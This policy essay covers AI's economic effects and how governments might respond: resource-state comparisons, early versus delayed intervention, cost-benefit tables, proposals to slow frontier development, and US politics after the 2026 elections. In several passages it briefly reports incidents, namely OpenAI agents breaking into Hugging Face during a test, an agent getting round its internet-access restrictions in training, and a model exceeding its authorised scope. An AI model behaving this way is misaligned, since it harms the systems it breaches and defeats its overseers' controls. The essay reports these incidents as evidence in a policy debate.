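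Countries that depend on oil provide a rough test of when rulers share wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers are more likely to share oil money when they fear a revolt.

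A government that doesn't need its people's work may still look after them if they can threaten its hold on power in some other way. Norwegians could vote theirs out. They had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before they discovered oil, which supports building strong institutions before the money arrives.

Norway also provides the best objection to the argument. People keep their votes when they stop working, and elected governments already provide fairly well for retired people. A supporter of early action could reply that retired people live alongside workers whom the government still needs. Elections are also safer when soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and AI could eventually replace them too.

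The lost-leverage argument is therefore stronger for autocracies, or over several decades, than for an established democracy in the next few years. It favours reforms that are hard for a later government to reverse, such as limits on how the state uses AI, over a benefit that the legislature sets every year.

### The case for waiting

The main danger of acting early is adopting the wrong measures. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

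In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against drastic early action. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because developing products, reorganising workplaces and getting regulatory approval all take time.

They also think estimates of catastrophic risk are too weak to guide policy. An insurer can price car insurance from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI risk have neither a comparable record nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

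Early restrictions could also do harm. Licences and limits on freely available models would leave powerful AI in fewer hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider dangerous in itself. If a licence cost $5 million a year in staff and audits, for example, it would take half of a start-up's $10 million revenue but only 0.1% of a larger company's $5 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This includes hiring technical experts, setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. They expect these measures to help however AI develops, a standard that OpenAI's proposal for incident reporting would easily meet but a licensing system would not.

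Politicians can also use a lack of evidence to reject fairly moderate rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. A government that insists on proof may have to wait for a disaster, because nobody can observe a mass-casualty attack before it happens and AI companies hold most of the information about near misses.

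Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should actively gather evidence, such as by funding research into how criminals actually use AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they also distinguished more clearly between job losses and misuse. Misuse could spread much faster because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise an office before using a new model.

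They still oppose broad restrictions on which models companies can release, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A few months' delay is useful mainly if hospitals and power companies use the time to improve their defences. They also point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, and that encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

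The attack on Hugging Face complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect badly behaved systems to fail in less important settings before anyone trusts them with consequential work, yet OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test. They also acknowledge that the US government has done little to build resilience, so their approach depends on officials becoming much better at ordinary policymaking.

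### Matching each policy to its evidence

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments use different evidence for different policies. Safety rules should follow what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Economic policy can mostly follow measurable effects, such as job losses and wage changes. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts.

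Governments would still have to put the necessary laws and systems in place in advance. A country could modernise its payment systems and legislate for automatic benefits now, but wait for unemployment to rise before paying anything extra. Sarma and colleagues accept that this might fail if AI suddenly replaced a large share of office workers, because retraining would be little use without new jobs to train for.

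They want governments to reconsider their plans if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Makrehchi would also watch whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. But a government that had made no preparations would already be in trouble by the time that became clear.

### The cost of acting too early or too late

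A simple calculation shows why it helps to separate building the machinery from using it. Let p be the probability of severe disruption within ten years, C the cost of preparing now, and L the loss that preparation would prevent if the disruption came. Preparing is worthwhile if:

p × L > C

Suppose a government could prevent $200 billion of losses by spending $10 billion on modern benefit systems. It could also prevent $2 trillion of losses by starting a large permanent programme ten years early, at a cost of $1 trillion. These figures are invented, but the comparison between a cheap measure and an expensive one is realistic.

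| Measure | Cost of acting too early | Expected loss from waiting if p is 10% | Expected loss from waiting if p is 60% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern benefit systems | $10 billion | $20 billion | $120 billion | 5% |
| Permanent programme | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $1.2 trillion | 50% |

The benefit systems are worth building at either probability, but the permanent programme is worth starting early only at 60 per cent. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive could therefore still agree to build the benefit systems.

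Waiting looks better if the government can catch up later. Suppose it could build the same systems for $10 billion once the disruption began and still prevent half of the losses. If the disruption had a 10 per cent chance of happening, waiting would have an expected cost of $11 billion, barely more than the $10 billion for acting now. The case for early preparation therefore depends heavily on how long the work takes.

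Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows p, and that L is almost as uncertain. The break-even figure partly avoids this problem, because a government has to decide only whether p is above 5 per cent. But the calculation assumes that early action helps. A badly designed licensing rule that protected one dominant company could leave people worse off whether or not AI disrupted the economy.

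### The case for slowing down

Taxes, wealth funds and benefits can work only if people still control the AI. A fund cannot collect dividends from companies that have lost control of their systems, and a tax authority can do little about an AI that ignores the law. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and companies may build one before anyone learns how, the obvious response is to give researchers more time.

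In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports developing it and scientists broadly agree that companies can do so safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, along with public figures from the political left and right.

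Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a milder approach. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build its successors had changed his mind. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

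Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Delaying AI development by a year would make a substantial difference at the present pace. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a one-year delay would mean that models on a given date could handle tasks only an eighth as long as they could have without it. Companies would have to develop AI at half speed for two years to create that delay.

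A slowdown could also do harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year slowdown could postpone some of those treatments by a year, and people would die in the meantime. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a delayed cure would still arrive, whereas people might never recover from losing control of AI. This argument is strong if the risk is real and the extra time reduces it, but weak if companies merely do the same research more slowly.

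Another objection concerns who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If today's leading companies negotiated a slowdown, they could become harder to overtake.

Karpf's objection is a reason to give the decision to a public authority, but it doesn't justify letting the race continue. Amodei also wants legislation and published principles for it in November (Amodei, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), but he thinks AI is advancing too quickly for companies to wait for laws.

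Governments could slow development without agreeing on a pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that compulsory safety tests before release would slow progress when it was fastest, though countries would probably have to act together to avoid giving an advantage to those without such rules. They also suggest speeding up some research now to make a later jump in AI's abilities less sudden, since AI would have fewer discoveries left to make all at once.

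### The pauses of 2026 and the White House's refusal

AI companies have already stopped some of their work, though mostly for short periods. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

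In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that a company will interrupt expensive work when it has a specific problem to fix. They are weaker evidence that rivals could slow down together for a year, because each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. A two-week pause also lasts only about a ninth of a four-month doubling time.

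Altman said he agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

The refusal matters because Amodei's plan needs government help. Competitors that agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law, and he acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult. The administration could have supported an exemption.

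Securing China's participation looks equally difficult. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Axios reported that the two countries agreed later in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. This could be useful in an emergency, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

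### What could pass after the November elections?

Trump will face a Democratic Congress from January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll doesn't show what those voters want, since someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of superintelligence could give the same answer.

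So far, incoming committee chairs have mainly promised investigations. Their statements cover AI companies, chip exports, data centres, surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Lau and colleagues' list of the main topics in lawmakers' promises does not include taxes on capital, a public wealth fund or benefits for displaced workers.

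Congress may also struggle to consider the proposals together, because different committees handle tax, labour and energy. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, the incumbent.

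The president's veto is a bigger obstacle. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override it. Most bills would also need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Congress can often change taxes without facing a filibuster, but the president can still veto the changes. Bills on electricity costs or incident reporting might attract enough Republicans, but a large new tax on capital almost certainly would not.

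States may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Many candidates promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, which states can regulate. Large taxes on capital would be harder for states to impose, because wealthy people and companies can move to another state.

Opinion polls show more support for caution about AI than for paying everyone an income. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent thought companies should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, but a Gallup survey the same year also found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

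In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 54 per cent of Americans opposed a federal payment of $1,000 a month for every adult and 45 per cent favoured it. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed, and they could change quickly if many people lost their jobs. Guaranteed public jobs were more popular than universal payments in the survey on automation that Dynan and colleagues cite, so a politician who wanted to help displaced workers might find it easier to start with public jobs.
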